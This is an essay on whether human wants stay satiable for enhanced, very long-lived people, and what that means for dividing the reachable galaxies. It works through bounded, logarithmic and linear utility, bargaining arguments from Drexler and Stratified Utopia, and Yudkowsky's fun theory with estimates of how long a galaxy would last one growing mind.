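# Whether desires stay satiable after cognitive enhancement and indefinitely long lives

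## The question and the ideas it needs

A desire is satiable if some finite amount of resources satisfies it fully, or so nearly that more adds almost nothing. It is open-ended if more always adds something that matters to the person, however much they already have. Whether human desires are satiable has become a practical question for people who think about settling space. Several writers, including the AI Futures Project in *AI 2040*, have sketched ways to divide the resources of other stars and galaxies among everyone now alive. A generous equal share is appealing partly because people expect human wants to level off long before anyone could use it up. That expectation is based on people with human brains and lifespans. Someone who lives for eons, or who runs on a computer and keeps enlarging their own mind, might want much more.

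### How much there is to share

The affectable universe is the part of the universe that something leaving Earth now could still reach. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, proposed the name and calculated the size. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even light sent out today will never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that limit. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, so there are roughly two and a half reachable galaxies per person.

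The figure is only approximate. Ord calculates 17.5 billion galaxies but rounds the number because the data are uncertain. The count includes galaxies of every size, so a share of two and a half galaxies is not the same as two and a half Milky Ways. Stars are a better unit, but estimates of their number also differ. Ord gives a range of 10²¹ to 10²³ for the affectable universe. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that Earth's radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, and Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* estimates that probes could reach about 4 × 10²⁰.

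| Estimate | Reachable stars | Stars per person | The same in Milky Ways of 10¹¹ stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbital | 4 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.5 |
| Ord, low end | 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 |
| *A Map of the Universe* | 2 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.4 |
| Ord, high end | 10²³ | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 120 |

Speed matters more than any of this. Only a traveller at the speed of light could reach all 20 billion galaxies. The reachable volume shrinks with the cube of the speed, so at a tenth of light speed only a thousandth of the matter is in range, or one galaxy for every 400 people. Delay matters much less. Ord calculates that waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach.

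*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) models aliens who expand fast and fill the universe early. If that model is right, other civilisations already own some of the 20 billion galaxies, or will by the time anyone from Earth arrives.

The count also assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. *ΛCDM* (2025), a paper on the standard model of cosmology, reports evidence at three to four standard deviations that the density varies, based on the DESI survey of more than 20 million galaxies and other data. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted a simple model in which dark energy has recently weakened. Under this model, given the data and starting assumptions, there is a 93.8% probability that the expansion will one day reverse and the universe will collapse. No life, however large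 its share, could outlast a collapse. Ord notes that if the expansion merely stopped accelerating, there would be no finite limit on the number of galaxies within reach, though neighbouring civilisations would probably impose one.

### Satiable and open-ended desire in numbers

How much this uncertainty matters depends on what people want. Economists describe wants with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to how well off a person is with an amount of resources r. A simple function for a satiable person is

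u(r) = r / (r + k)

where k is the amount that takes the person halfway to complete satisfaction. Let r count star systems and let k be one. Then one star system gives half of all the value the person could ever get, nine give 90%, and ninety-nine give 99%. The part still missing is always k / (r + k), so with a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars it comes to about one part in 10¹¹. A second galaxy would recover half of that sliver. One star system is already a lavish halfway mark, since by Arbital's admittedly loose estimate a single star could support at least 10²⁵ human-equivalent lives.

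Value of this kind is bounded, meaning that no amount of resources can raise it above a fixed ceiling. The function still never stops rising, so it meets the economist's formal condition of "non-satiation", which requires only that some better bundle of goods always exists, however small the improvement.

For the simplest open-ended desire, value rises linearly with resources r, u(r) = r. Half the resources give half the value, and the billionth galaxy adds as much value as the first.

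A desire can have diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit adds less than the one before, and still be open-ended rather than satiable. A reader commenting on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, gives the logarithm as an example, since its returns diminish but it has no ceiling. If a person's utility is the logarithm of the number of stars they hold, a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars gives them only about half the utility of the whole affectable universe, with its 2 × 10²¹ stars.

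The contrast between the bounded and the linear function explains why people hope for a bargain. If a satiable person and a linear person each start with two and a half galaxies, the satiable person can give the other all but a tenth of one galaxy and lose less than one part in ten billion of their possible value. The linear person's holding nearly doubles. Almost anything offered in return would make the exchange worthwhile for both, such as getting some resources earlier or a star system closer to home.

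Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes the same bargain between groups. People with common-sense ideas of a good society take the Milky Way, people who want as much well-being as possible take every other galaxy, and each group gets a future close to the best it can imagine. Suppose all 8.2 billion people now alive were in the first group and k were one star system. The Milky Way would then give each of them about twelve systems and 92% of the possible value. A hundred galaxies of that size would bring them above 99.9%, and the second group would hardly notice the loss. Giving each person a whole galaxy would take about 41% of the 20 billion galaxies, a very large concession from anyone whose values are linear. The second group gives up little in the bargain only because satiable people can accept far less than an equal share.

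When two parties both have linear desires, the easy gains from trade disappear, because one side loses about as much from each galaxy that changes hands as the other gains. But Forethought says the two sides may find a "hybrid good", a single use of resources that both value highly, such as a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* adds that people with linear desires may still gain a lot by jointly funding something they all value, but that other kinds of moral trade will probably work less well among them.

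This all assumes that a satiable person stays satiable, which in the formula means that k stays small. If k is one star system, even the lowest star count and travel at a tenth of light speed leave each person with about 50 million stars, and so within about one part in 50 million of the maximum possible value. If k rises to one galaxy, a share of two and a half galaxies gives only 71% of that value. If k rises to a thousand galaxies, the same share gives 0.25%. The curve is still bounded, but it is almost a straight line over the range that matters, so the person will bargain much as a linear person does.

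### Four ways demand could grow

A person's lifetime demand for resources can be written roughly as

D = T × s × (m + g)

where T is the length of the life in calendar years, s is how fast the mind runs compared with an ordinary human one, m is what it costs to run the mind for one year of its own experience, and g is the cost of the other things it wants in that year. Each letter can grow separately.

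Living longer raises T. Living ten times as long at the same standard of living takes ten times the resources, even if what the person wants on any given day doesn't change.

Thinking faster raises s. Subjective time is time as a mind experiences it, so a mind running at a thousand times human speed lives through a thousand subjective years in each calendar year. If each subjective year uses as much of a person's share as before, the share provides the same amount of experience but runs out a thousand times sooner by the calendar.

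A larger mind raises m because it has more memory, more going on at once, and perhaps more kinds of perception, so every experienced year takes more computation.

New tastes raise g, and they can also replace one utility function with another, which the other changes cannot do by themselves. Forethought gives examples of purely selfish wants that never level off. Someone might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. A person who acquires a taste like that no longer has a ceiling on their utility.

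Because the terms multiply, modest-looking changes in each can greatly increase demand. A thousandfold rise in all four makes demand a billion times larger. If k began at one star system and grew in proportion, it would end at 10⁹ star systems, a hundredth of a galaxy, and a whole galaxy would still give the person about 99% of the possible value. Whether a generous share remains enough therefore depends on how far demand grows and whether the person's utility keeps its ceiling.

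### Satisfied today and satisfied over a whole life

People can have everything they want at every moment and still have an open-ended desire for more moments. Suppose a person needs an amount c of resources each year to be perfectly content, and having more would not improve the year. A total stock R then supports R/c contented years. If each of these years adds the same value v, the value of the whole life is v × R/c, which is linear in R even though the person is satiable within each year.

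*contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bases its case on this point. It argues that mansions have steeply diminishing returns but years of life may not, and that the number of years a person can live rises almost in proportion to the usable energy they control. The owner of a thousand galaxies would therefore live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one.

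Even if more years are available, it takes a separate argument to show that they are worth having. If the person would be content with some finite number of years, the value of the life levels off once the stock of resources covers them, and the desire is satiable in both senses. Much of the disagreement about very long lives is about whether such a number exists. Satisfaction over the whole life is the harder test, and the one that matters for dividing resources, because a fixed share of space has to last a whole life.

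### Wanting more and having a claim to more

Wanting a thousand galaxies would not by itself entitle an enhanced person to them. Philosophers discuss this problem using the utility monster, an imaginary creature that gets more happiness from resources than everyone else put together. Duncan MacIntosh explains that a utilitarian who counts only total happiness has to give it everything. MacIntosh raises a parallel difficulty, the "needs monster", for theories of distribution by need. Most people balk at both results, which suggests they don't think a larger appetite or need automatically entitles someone to a larger share.

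Conversely, a person can have a claim to resources they have no use for. *If the stars were given out today* divides the affectable universe in proportion to present wealth. People worth less than $10,000 get on average about 3% of a Milky Way's stars each, and people worth more than $50 billion get about five million Milky Ways each. The essay remarks that it is hard to imagine anyone's appetite going unsatisfied. This holds with k at one star system, where the poorest group's average share falls short of full satisfaction by about one part in three billion. But facts about appetite can't settle whether a fortune made on Earth gives its owner a claim to five million galaxies.

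### The views in dispute

Four views compete on what would happen to desire:

- Wants level off, and they stay level even in enhanced people with very long lives.
- A good life needs endless growth, a demand whose limits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has tried to calculate.
- A very long life exhausts a person's desires, or changes the person so much that someone else ends up living it.
- People who can edit their own minds will choose how much they want.

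Each person's share of space could be fixed or scaling. A fixed share would be set once and would not change, whatever its holder later came to want. A scaling share would grow or shrink as its holder's desires, needs or capacities changed.

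## The view that wants level off and stay level

This view doesn't require wants to stop growing soon. As long as utility stays bounded, even someone who needs a billion times as much as an ordinary human would be almost content with one galaxy.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) suggests that the benefits of more material resources may diminish so much that advanced societies, including societies of AIs, have no incentive to colonise entire galaxies. That might explain why astronomers see no sign of them. This explanation works only if nearly everyone is satiable, because one faction with an open-ended desire could fill a galaxy while everybody else stayed at home. A plan for dividing space can still work if a few people want everything, as long as the rest will settle for little.

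### The argument from riches

Two people argued about this view in the comments on Matthew Barnett's 2023 post, *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*. Barnett predicted that if people learn to make AI do what they want, they will use it mostly to raise their own consumption. Barnett based this on how people spend money now. In 2019 the median American household put 3.1% of its spending into voluntary gifts and charity, and Barnett saw little reason to think that enormous wealth would turn people into saints. Barnett expects people to want a return on their investment even when they settle space.

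A commenter asked what selfish consumption could even look like a million years from now. They expected selfish desires to be "fairly easily satiated once everyone is much much richer", after which most resources would go to "scalable" moral values, open-ended ones such as the wish for as many happy beings as possible. They admitted that "it might just be my imagination failing me".

Barnett replied that the debate is complicated and that it is very unclear whether selfish preferences can be satiated. People today are much richer than their ancestors, yet they don't obviously give away a larger fraction of their income.

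The reply is stronger evidence against one half of the commenter's prediction than the other. If a person's utility is logarithmic both in what they consume and in what they give away, they will give away the same fraction of their income however rich they become. If their own consumption has a ceiling and their giving is logarithmic, the fraction they give will rise towards 100% once their income is far above what they need. A steady fraction therefore suggests that spending on moral values is not about to dominate people's budgets, and that most people are not yet near a ceiling on their selfish wants, if they have one. It can't show that there is no ceiling, because past growth in income covers only a tiny part of the range between a modern salary and a galaxy.

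Forethought looks at billionaires, who together own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, that would bring in $800 billion a year without reducing their capital. They give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of that income, but they don't consume all of the rest. Those who leave most of their money invested may want the control that comes with it, or may have no plan for it. *Limited and unlimited wants examined* (2022), from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, reports that always wanting more may be less typical among people at ordinary incomes than researchers had assumed.

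### How growth weakens the case for greed

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues for sharing in a way that does not depend on anyone being fully satisfied. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler considers two parties who divide a stock of resources between them. "Paretotopian" futures are ones that a wide range of people would strongly prefer to the present and in which almost nobody is worse off.

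In Drexler's example, two parties divide a stock of resources. If the stock is fixed, whatever one party gains the other loses. If it grows by 50%, both can gain, but each still has a strong incentive to take 90% of the new total instead of half. If it grows a thousandfold, half of the new total and 90% of it look much alike compared with what the parties started with, and each party cares more about getting some large share than about getting the larger one.

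Drexler uses logarithmic utility, under which going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. With natural logarithms, a party that takes 90% instead of half always adds 0.59 to its utility, whatever the size of the total, while the gain from sharing equally increases as the total grows. If each party starts with half of the old stock, 50% growth shared equally adds 0.41 to its utility, and taking 90% would more than double that gain. Thousandfold growth shared equally adds 6.91, and taking 90% would increase that gain by only 9%, to 7.50. Even a party left with a tenth of the new total would have 200 times what it started with.

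Conflict makes the greedy option even worse, because a party that tries to take 90% may provoke a fight and lose. The table shows how likely success must be for trying to take 90% to be a better bet than an equal split, assuming that a party that fails keeps only what it had at the start. In the last column, k equals each party's starting holding, so both begin half satisfied.

| Growth in total resources | Linear utility | Logarithmic utility | Bounded utility |
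|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 29% | 41% | 44% |
| 1,000 times | 56% | 92% | 99.9% |

A logarithmic desire is open-ended, so the argument can work for people whose wants never level off, if their returns diminish steeply enough. It is much weaker for people with linear desires, because no amount of growth raises their threshold for gambling above 56%, which is only slightly better than even odds.

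Drexler mentions satiable desires as a further reason for optimism, along with information goods, which any number of people can use at once. Status is harder to deal with. Everyone could still have a high standard of living despite great inequality, but Drexler concedes that people who value power over others remain a problem.

The argument also depends on people facing the whole expansion as a single decision, a condition Drexler gives in a footnote. Most people with $100,000 a year to spend would care far more about doubling it than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million a year. The logarithm treats the two doublings as equal, so it doesn't capture this preference. Drexler concludes that the value of an outcome depends on where a person stands when comparing it with other outcomes. At 3.5% a year, Drexler's figure for typical growth of the world economy, a thousandfold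 rise takes about 200 years, so nobody would face it as one choice.

Someone who has held 500 units for a million years no longer compares 500 and 900 with the half unit they once had. Under logarithmic utility, going from 500 to 900 still adds 0.59, but the large gain from half a unit to 500, which once made that step look small, is far in the past. Drexler's argument therefore gives people a good reason to agree before the growth happens, but much less reason to stay content with the agreement afterwards.

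### Near wants and far wants

The 2025 essay *Stratified Utopia* comes closer to addressing whether wants would stay modest. It divides a person's values into two clusters. Mundane values, such as partying at the weekend, being admired by friends and raising children, saturate at human-scale quantities. They give more weight to the near future than the far future, and concern physical things and places. Exotic values, such as maximising the total well-being in the universe, are linear in resources. They weigh all times equally, and a computer simulation may satisfy them as well as physical matter does.

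The essay's central claim is that the two clusters of values call for different resources. Mundane values need resources close to Earth in space and time, perhaps those of the solar system or the local cluster of galaxies over the next million years. Exotic values can use galaxies billions of light years away and times trillions of years from now. The author therefore thinks each cluster could get 99% of what it calls for. The resulting cosmos would have layers. The innermost would be today's world without atrocities such as factory farming. In layers further out, people would live for centuries, redesign their bodies or inhabit virtual worlds. The outermost might contain nothing that anyone today would recognise as a person.

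A footnote models the bargain. The mundane side values all the near resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, and the exotic side does the reverse. Each side gets 50.5 if they split everything evenly, but 100 if the mundane side takes everything near and the exotic side takes everything distant. Neither side in this model has diminishing returns. The deal works because the two sides want different things, and satiability matters only as a reason why someone with mundane values would value distant galaxies so little.

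Suppose that, in the same model, the mundane side came to value near and distant resources equally, at 100 each. Nash bargaining, the essay's main bargaining rule, picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. It would give the mundane side everything near and about a quarter of everything distant, and each side's gain would fall by half, from 49.5 to about 25. If the mundane side came to value distant resources a hundred times as much as near ones, as the exotic side does, neither side could gain by trading.

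The author gives five reasons to expect the two clusters to go on wanting different things:

- Some commitments are to particular places, such as Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges, and no distant copy would do.
- People may deliberately fix their present values early, because they see that bigger appetites would bring them into competition for resources they don't care about now.
- People decide how far to revise their own values. Someone whose first concern is protecting their family will resist any process of reflection that would weaken it.
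- The division may come very early, before mundane values have had time to change.
- Exotic values may grow as fast as mundane ones, which would preserve the gap between them.

Only some of these reasons bear on what an enhanced person would want. An early division settles who gets what before desires change, but it doesn't affect the desires. Under the last reason, mundane wants may still grow, and a constant gap helps little in a universe of fixed size. Devotion to a sacred place is the most persuasive reason, since more computing power would not obviously make a believer want a second Jerusalem, but it applies to few other things people want.

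Some of the reasons on the other side would apply even to people who never enhance themselves. A person with modest wants might tell an AI to make them as much money as possible, and the AI would pursue distant galaxies that its owner has no use for. People also want to outrank one another, and the author has two answers to this. First, rivals would compete over the price of what they own, and scarce land near Earth would cost far more than a distant star. Rich people today, similarly, don't show off by the total weight of their possessions. Second, a race for status wastes resources without changing the ranking, so the rivals have reason to call it off. Both answers are plausible for rivals who can make and keep an agreement, but the author allows that uncoordinated markets or war could still produce the race.

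Contact with superintelligence is a deeper worry. A person who came to understand the world in terms of fundamental physics might stop seeing the here and now as special, or a sacred site as a distinct object. Someone who spent years among AIs might come to care about digital minds as much as biological ones. These changes would come from learning, without anyone trying to want more, and they would make distant resources useful to people who once had no interest in them. The economist Robin Hanson also predicts that competition will eventually favour whoever plans furthest ahead. People with modest wants might keep them and still lose control of most resources to people who want more.

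Aliens could also cause a shortage by limiting how much territory humanity gets. The essay applies the model of fast-expanding aliens from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* and estimates that humanity will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, which the author fears might be too little to saturate mundane wants. At 10¹¹ stars per galaxy, even 100,000 galaxies would provide about 1.2 million stars for each person now alive. That would be plenty for ordinary humans, so the fear makes sense only if wants have already grown enormously.

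*Stratified Utopia* gives its outcome a probability of roughly 5%, found by multiplying the probabilities of four conditions: resources go to whoever values them most (75%), mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when resources are divided (50%), the two still call for different resources at that time (45%), and the division lasts (30%). The author calls the multiplication naive, says further thought could easily change the numbers, and gives a range of 5 to 10% in a later comment.

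The 5% is therefore not the probability that human desires stay satiable. The 45% is closer, but it applies only to the moment of division. It also leaves out conflicts between people who want very little, such as those who would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple in Jerusalem and those who would mourn the loss of the mosque that now stands on the site. The 30% covers whether wants stay modest over the following eons, but it also covers worlds in which desires change and nobody can undo the original division.

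### Satiable and linear wants in one person

Most people have both selfish and altruistic wants, and Forethought draws a hopeful argument from this, which it then qualifies. Selfish wants usually have quickly diminishing returns, while the returns on altruistic wants diminish slowly, or not at all if those wants are linear. A person with little money spends it mainly on themselves. As they grow richer, each further unit spent on themselves adds less, until it adds less than a unit spent on others. With a large enough fortune, even someone with only a weak wish to do good would devote almost all of it to that wish.

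Forethought accepts the mechanism but not the hopeful conclusion. The mechanism implies only that a vast fortune will go to whichever of its owner's wants diminishes most slowly, and that want might be a selfish one, such as collecting galaxies.

A small want of this kind can stay hidden until its owner is very rich. Take the bounded utility function with k at one star and add a trace of linear desire:

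u(r) = r / (r + 1) + r / 10¹²

The linear part of this person's utility is so weak that it takes a trillion stars to add as much value as all their ordinary wants combined. With one star, it adds practically nothing, so on Earth neither the person nor anyone who met them could have known that they weren't fully satiable. But beyond about a million stars, each further star adds more through the linear part than through the rest. If the person had 2.4 × 10¹¹ stars, doubling that number would raise their total utility by 19%.

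The timing of a bargain matters for the same reason. Forethought says that if people bargain now, those with this mixture of preferences might get most of what they want from goods with steeply diminishing returns. Once they are very rich, they already have those goods, and only the linear part is left to bargain over. Superintelligent advice may also lead more people to adopt linear values after reflection. Forethought guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as among people in general. If all altruists have linear preferences, about a tenth of people would have them. This estimate is rough, but if a tenth of humanity competed for every galaxy, the terms would change for everyone else.

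People with linear desires might also come to own more than a tenth of the resources. Forethought notes that people who care as much about the far future as about the present tend to save more, so their wealth grows faster. They may save for selfish reasons or for a mistaken ideology as easily as for good reasons.

Where satiable and linear people do face each other, Forethought expects some obstacles to trade to disappear. Superintelligence could make contracts impossible to break and the cost of negotiating trivial. But several things could still block the deal or spoil it:

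- One side can make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat great numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Bob's modest needs don't protect him. On views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the value of the future.
- A small group may hold all the power, so that most people's values have no one to bargain for them.
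- A majority may ban what a minority values. A satiable majority with no use for distant galaxies could still forbid what others want to do there.
- Voters may use a collective decision to show loyalty to their group, and never consider what they would gain from a trade.

Forethought still recommends setting aside a small fraction of all resources for views that are easy to satisfy. That advice is good even if a tenth of people are insatiable. It helps someone less if they are easy to satisfy when the resources are divided but become harder to satisfy later.

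### The limits of introspection

Much of the confidence that wants level off comes from people examining their own wants. *Stratified Utopia* considers how it would feel to learn that the universe is ten times larger than anyone thought, and reports that the part of the self that enjoys weekend parties is not at all excited. That part also doesn't mind if the universe turns out to be a tenth of the size. The paper then questions this result, because people think about distant things abstractly and nearby things concretely, and someone with an actual decision to make about distant resources might find that they cared after all.

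The author is also an unenhanced human with an ordinary lifespan. Introspection can give a fair idea of how much one person wants now, but not of how much the same person would want with a mind a thousand times larger. The commenter who replied to Barnett conceded much the same by allowing for a failure of imagination. This limitation affects both sides, since someone who can't imagine an enhanced person's wants can't tell that they would be unlimited either.

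The thought experiment has a different result if it varies time instead of the number of galaxies. Someone would be horrified to learn that they would have a tenth as many weekends as they expected, especially the part of them that enjoys parties. Many people would welcome ten times as many. So a person can be indifferent to the number of galaxies and still strongly want more years, which also take resources.

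People who want a modest life near Earth with no fixed end want something that no finite stock of resources can provide. *Stratified Utopia* makes room for this desire, although it does not count it as a desire for more. It considers leaving the whole cosmos to mundane values for a million years and then handing it over to exotic ones. It rejects this because somebody's descendants would face eviction when the million years were up, and it notes that mundane values are in some sense concerned with the long term after all.

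Barnett's household budgets and Drexler's windfall example both concern how much a person consumes in a year. In the formula for lifetime demand, annual consumption is mainly g, the resources needed for the things a person wants besides running their own mind. Neither argument has much bearing on T, the length of the life, and T can undo Drexler's result. If someone values every extra year as much as the last, their utility is linear in resources, and the chance of success they would need before trying to grab 90% of a thousandfold expansion drops from 92% to 56%.

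The size of the mind, m, gets even less attention. *Stratified Utopia* deals with enhancement mostly by moving it elsewhere. Unfamiliar kinds of mind live in the outer layers, and when people in the inner layers die, they can move outwards if they would endorse this on reflection. A reader asked whether anyone who wanted to live forever or have a mechanical body would have to leave Earth. The author thought this was a plausible bargain, but that it might be unnecessary if the neighbours didn't mind. The author also imagined everyone staying on Earth while millions of copies of each person lived in space, with the Earth copies perhaps agreeing to remain traditional humans. The Earth copies would then have modest wants because they had agreed never to change. People might choose simple tastes this way, but the copies in space would have made no such promise, and each would have as good a claim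 as the Earth copy to be the person whose desires are in question.

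## The view that a good life needs endless growth

The arguments for modest wants mostly leave out the size of the mind. Some theologians, and many transhumanists (people who want to use technology to move beyond human limits), think nobody can live well for long unless their mind keeps growing. If they are right, a person with an enlarged mind and an endless life will always have a use for more resources, and a plan for dividing space has to account for how fast that need grows. On assumptions that Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2009, a galaxy would last one person about 15,000 years.

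### From heaven to outer space

In *Moses and the Vision of God*, a fourth-century commentary on Exodus, Gregory of Nyssa asks why Moses begged to see God's face after meeting God so many times. Gregory answers that every glimpse made Moses want the next one more. He argues that God is infinite, so no vision could complete the search, and that God granted Moses's desire by leaving it unfulfilled. Gregory thinks spiritual activity is the only kind that grows stronger with use.

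*Imagine That* (2016), an article on Gregory's doctrine, distinguishes this from greed. Someone who stays hungry however much they eat makes no progress, whereas Gregory's believer moves further into goodness with every step. Gregory sometimes pictured the soul as a glass in the ocean that stretches as it fills, so it can always take in more.

The article raises two difficulties. First, a finite soul might be completely satisfied at its own size, just as an ordinary glass in the ocean is full. Second, a soul that improves without limit may not remain the same soul, just as adding words to a sentence makes it a different sentence. Gregory replies to the second that a soul, unlike a sentence, has a capacity that grows through its own activity. The article finds no literal version of the doctrine that works, and suggests reading it as a thought experiment.

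Later versions of the idea also have trouble explaining why a mind whose desires are already satisfied would need to grow. Enlarging a mind makes room for new desires, but supporters need a separate argument to show that anyone needs to enlarge it.

Leibniz took a similar view of happiness in *Principles of Nature and Grace Based on Reason* (1714). He argued that happiness has to be "a perpetual progression towards new pleasures and new perfections", not a state with nothing left to desire, because nobody can ever know an infinite God completely. He also thought such a state would numb the mind.

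Gregory and Leibniz both describe an open-ended desire that uses up nothing, since one soul's knowledge of God takes nothing away from another's. If enhanced people wanted only this kind of growth, it would not be a problem for a plan to divide the galaxies.

The transhumanist version of this view does require growth on the scale of galaxies. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) puts "Boundless Expansion" first among the principles of the Extropians, an early transhumanist movement. The principle calls for greater intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and expansion into the universe "without end". More argued that people can't be satisfied with themselves as they are, because an inquiring mind can always picture a better self. But a life without improvement isn't necessarily bad just because improvement is always imaginable.

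More later renamed the principle "Perpetual Progress" because some people had taken the old name to mean that Extropians wanted to "pave over the universe" (More 2000). The 2003 version, which Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* describes as still current, keeps the aims of more intelligence and an open-ended lifespan. The new name allows for progress that takes up no extra territory, though greater intelligence may well need more matter to run on.

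The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge suggested that a very long life might require mental growth. In the Wired interview *Singular Visionary* (2010), he said he dreamed of becoming much smarter and living forever, but thought it strange to want 10,000 years with only a human mind. Such a life would be like a tape loop, he said, because people don't have enough depth to fill the time.

### Why nobody should carve 162,329 table legs

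Fun theory is Yudkowsky's name for the study of what would make very long and enhanced lives worth living, and whether it would run out. "Fun" here includes love, learning and difficult work as well as amusement. Yudkowsky first attempted such a theory in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), which he replaced with a series of LessWrong posts in December 2008 and January 2009. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* presents the series as an answer to people who expect any utopia to be dull. The philosopher Bernard Williams had already argued that an endless life would become boring.

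Yudkowsky's post "Complex Novelty" begins with a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* that he finds horrifying. The character Peer is a human mind running on a computer, and software gives him a new passion at random intervals. He has spent 67 years studying the brain, written more than 300 comic operas and proved new results in mathematics. He now carves table legs, and after making 162,329 of them he can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

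The complaint is that Peer learned nothing from the latest table leg that he hadn't learned from the others. Yudkowsky explains this with the Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen one learns several deep things while solving it, such as how to use a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces without disturbing the rest, and why some arrangements are impossible. The second scrambled Cube may still be difficult, but there is much less left to learn, and so less of the enjoyment that comes from learning. A solver can learn a little more from a larger Cube or a four-dimensional one.

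As a mind becomes more intelligent, some problems become trivial and others that were impossible come within reach. A smarter mind generalises better, so it sees that two problems are really the same and should get bored sooner. A chimpanzee can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a person, but it can't understand a Rubik's Cube at all. The problems worth a mind's time are those it finds neither trivial nor impossible, and Yudkowsky thinks a growing mind gains more of these than it loses. A human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but people seem to have far more than four times as many ways to enjoy themselves.

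Any estimate of how much the supply of fun grows with intelligence is a guess. A mind of N bits can represent about 2^N problems, of which only a small fraction are worth solving. Yudkowsky argues that even if the number of worthwhile problems grew only as N², there would still be far more than anyone could get through. In 2002 he made the stronger claim that the supply of fun grows exponentially with linear increases in intelligence, though he admitted that he had no mathematics to prove it. The evidence for both claims is a single comparison between apes and humans, which isn't enough to determine whether the growth is quadratic, cubic or exponential.

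It is even harder to tell whether the supply is infinite. Yudkowsky's best hint comes from Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers. The Busy Beaver number for n is the most steps that a machine with n internal states can take and still eventually stop. For one to five states the numbers are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, and no single program can calculate the number for every n. So there may always be new behaviour that nobody could deduce from what they already know. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive. One reader replied that the search could become routine. Someone who had found enough of these machines would know what finding another was like, just as the reader had visited enough churches to picture the next one without going in.

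In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) tried to state the question formally. They define a function that takes a mind and a piece of information, and is true if that mind would enjoy turning the information into knowledge. There are infinitely many pieces of information, but they can't prove that the function is true for infinitely many of them. Novelty worth having might run out, even though new truths are easy to find. Yudkowsky's example of a dull new truth is that 845 times 109 is 92,105.

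Ziesche and Yampolskiy also describe "process fun", which is enjoyment that doesn't depend on new information, such as going back to a favourite painting in a different mood. A reader of "Complex Novelty" similarly said that tennis stays interesting as long as there is an opponent of about equal skill. Neither pleasure obviously requires a larger mind. On his 2002 page, Yudkowsky first presents solving complex new problems as a sufficient source of fun, possibly among others, but later calls an ever-growing supply of such problems necessary as well as sufficient.

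"Complex Novelty" weakens the case for growth in one way. If a human-sized mind already has more to enjoy than it could ever get through, it doesn't need to grow to avoid running out. Yudkowsky disagrees on this point with Vinge, who thought 10,000 years would be too long for a human mind. Yudkowsky favors growth because experience accumulates. He doubts that one human brain could stay coherent while holding unrelated memories of every lesson, story and adventure in human history. His summary of the series, *31 Laws of Fun*, therefore recommends that people get smarter fast enough to make sense of their old experiences, but no faster than they can absorb the new intelligence.

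### How long a galaxy would last

The post "Continuous Improvement", from January 2009, tries to put numbers on the growth. Suppose the value of a year of life, V, rises as the cube of the size of the mind, N, and suppose people insist that each year be 2% better than the one before:

V ∝ N³, with V multiplied by 1.02 each year

The mind then has to grow by about 0.66% a year, and the time it takes to become ten times larger is

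3 × ln 10 / ln 1.02 ≈ 349 years

Yudkowsky rounds this to 350 years. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, which is 80 tenfold steps, so it lasts 28,000 years.

That calculation starts from a mind the size of one atom. A human brain has about 10²⁶ atoms, and a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars has about 10⁶⁸. Growing from the size of a brain to the size of a galaxy takes 42 tenfold steps, or about 14,700 years. A mind that started at the size of a brain would use up the whole observable universe in about 18,800 years.

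Nobody knows what rate of growth people would insist on or how value depends on size. The table shows how many years a galaxy would last one person under other assumptions.

| Improvement required each year | If value is proportional to size | If value rises as the cube of size |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 2% | 4,900 | 14,700 |
| 0.1% | 97,000 | 290,000 |
| 0.001% | 9.7 million | 29 million |

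All of these times are short compared with the lifetimes of stars. Even with the cube rule, people would have to be content with an improvement of about 0.00003% a year to make a galaxy last a billion years.

If the value of a year instead doubled every time a person added one more human brain's worth of matter, a 2% annual improvement would need only one extra brain every 35 years. A galaxy would then have enough atoms for about 3.5 × 10⁴³ years. This assumption resembles Yudkowsky's view in 2002. The 2009 post does not rule it out, and says only that worthwhile problems and insights probably don't multiply faster than exponentially with size. The difference between 15,000 years and 10⁴³ years therefore depends on how value grows with brain size, which nobody has measured.

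People might also accept linear growth, in which a mind adds the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. Suppose someone adds one brain's worth of matter every 50 years. A galaxy has enough atoms for 5 × 10⁴³ years of this, although the energy to power so large a mind would run out much sooner. Under the cube rule, this person's life improves by more than 2% a year for the first century. After 15,000 years, their mind is about 300 times its original size and their life still improves, but by only 0.02% a year.

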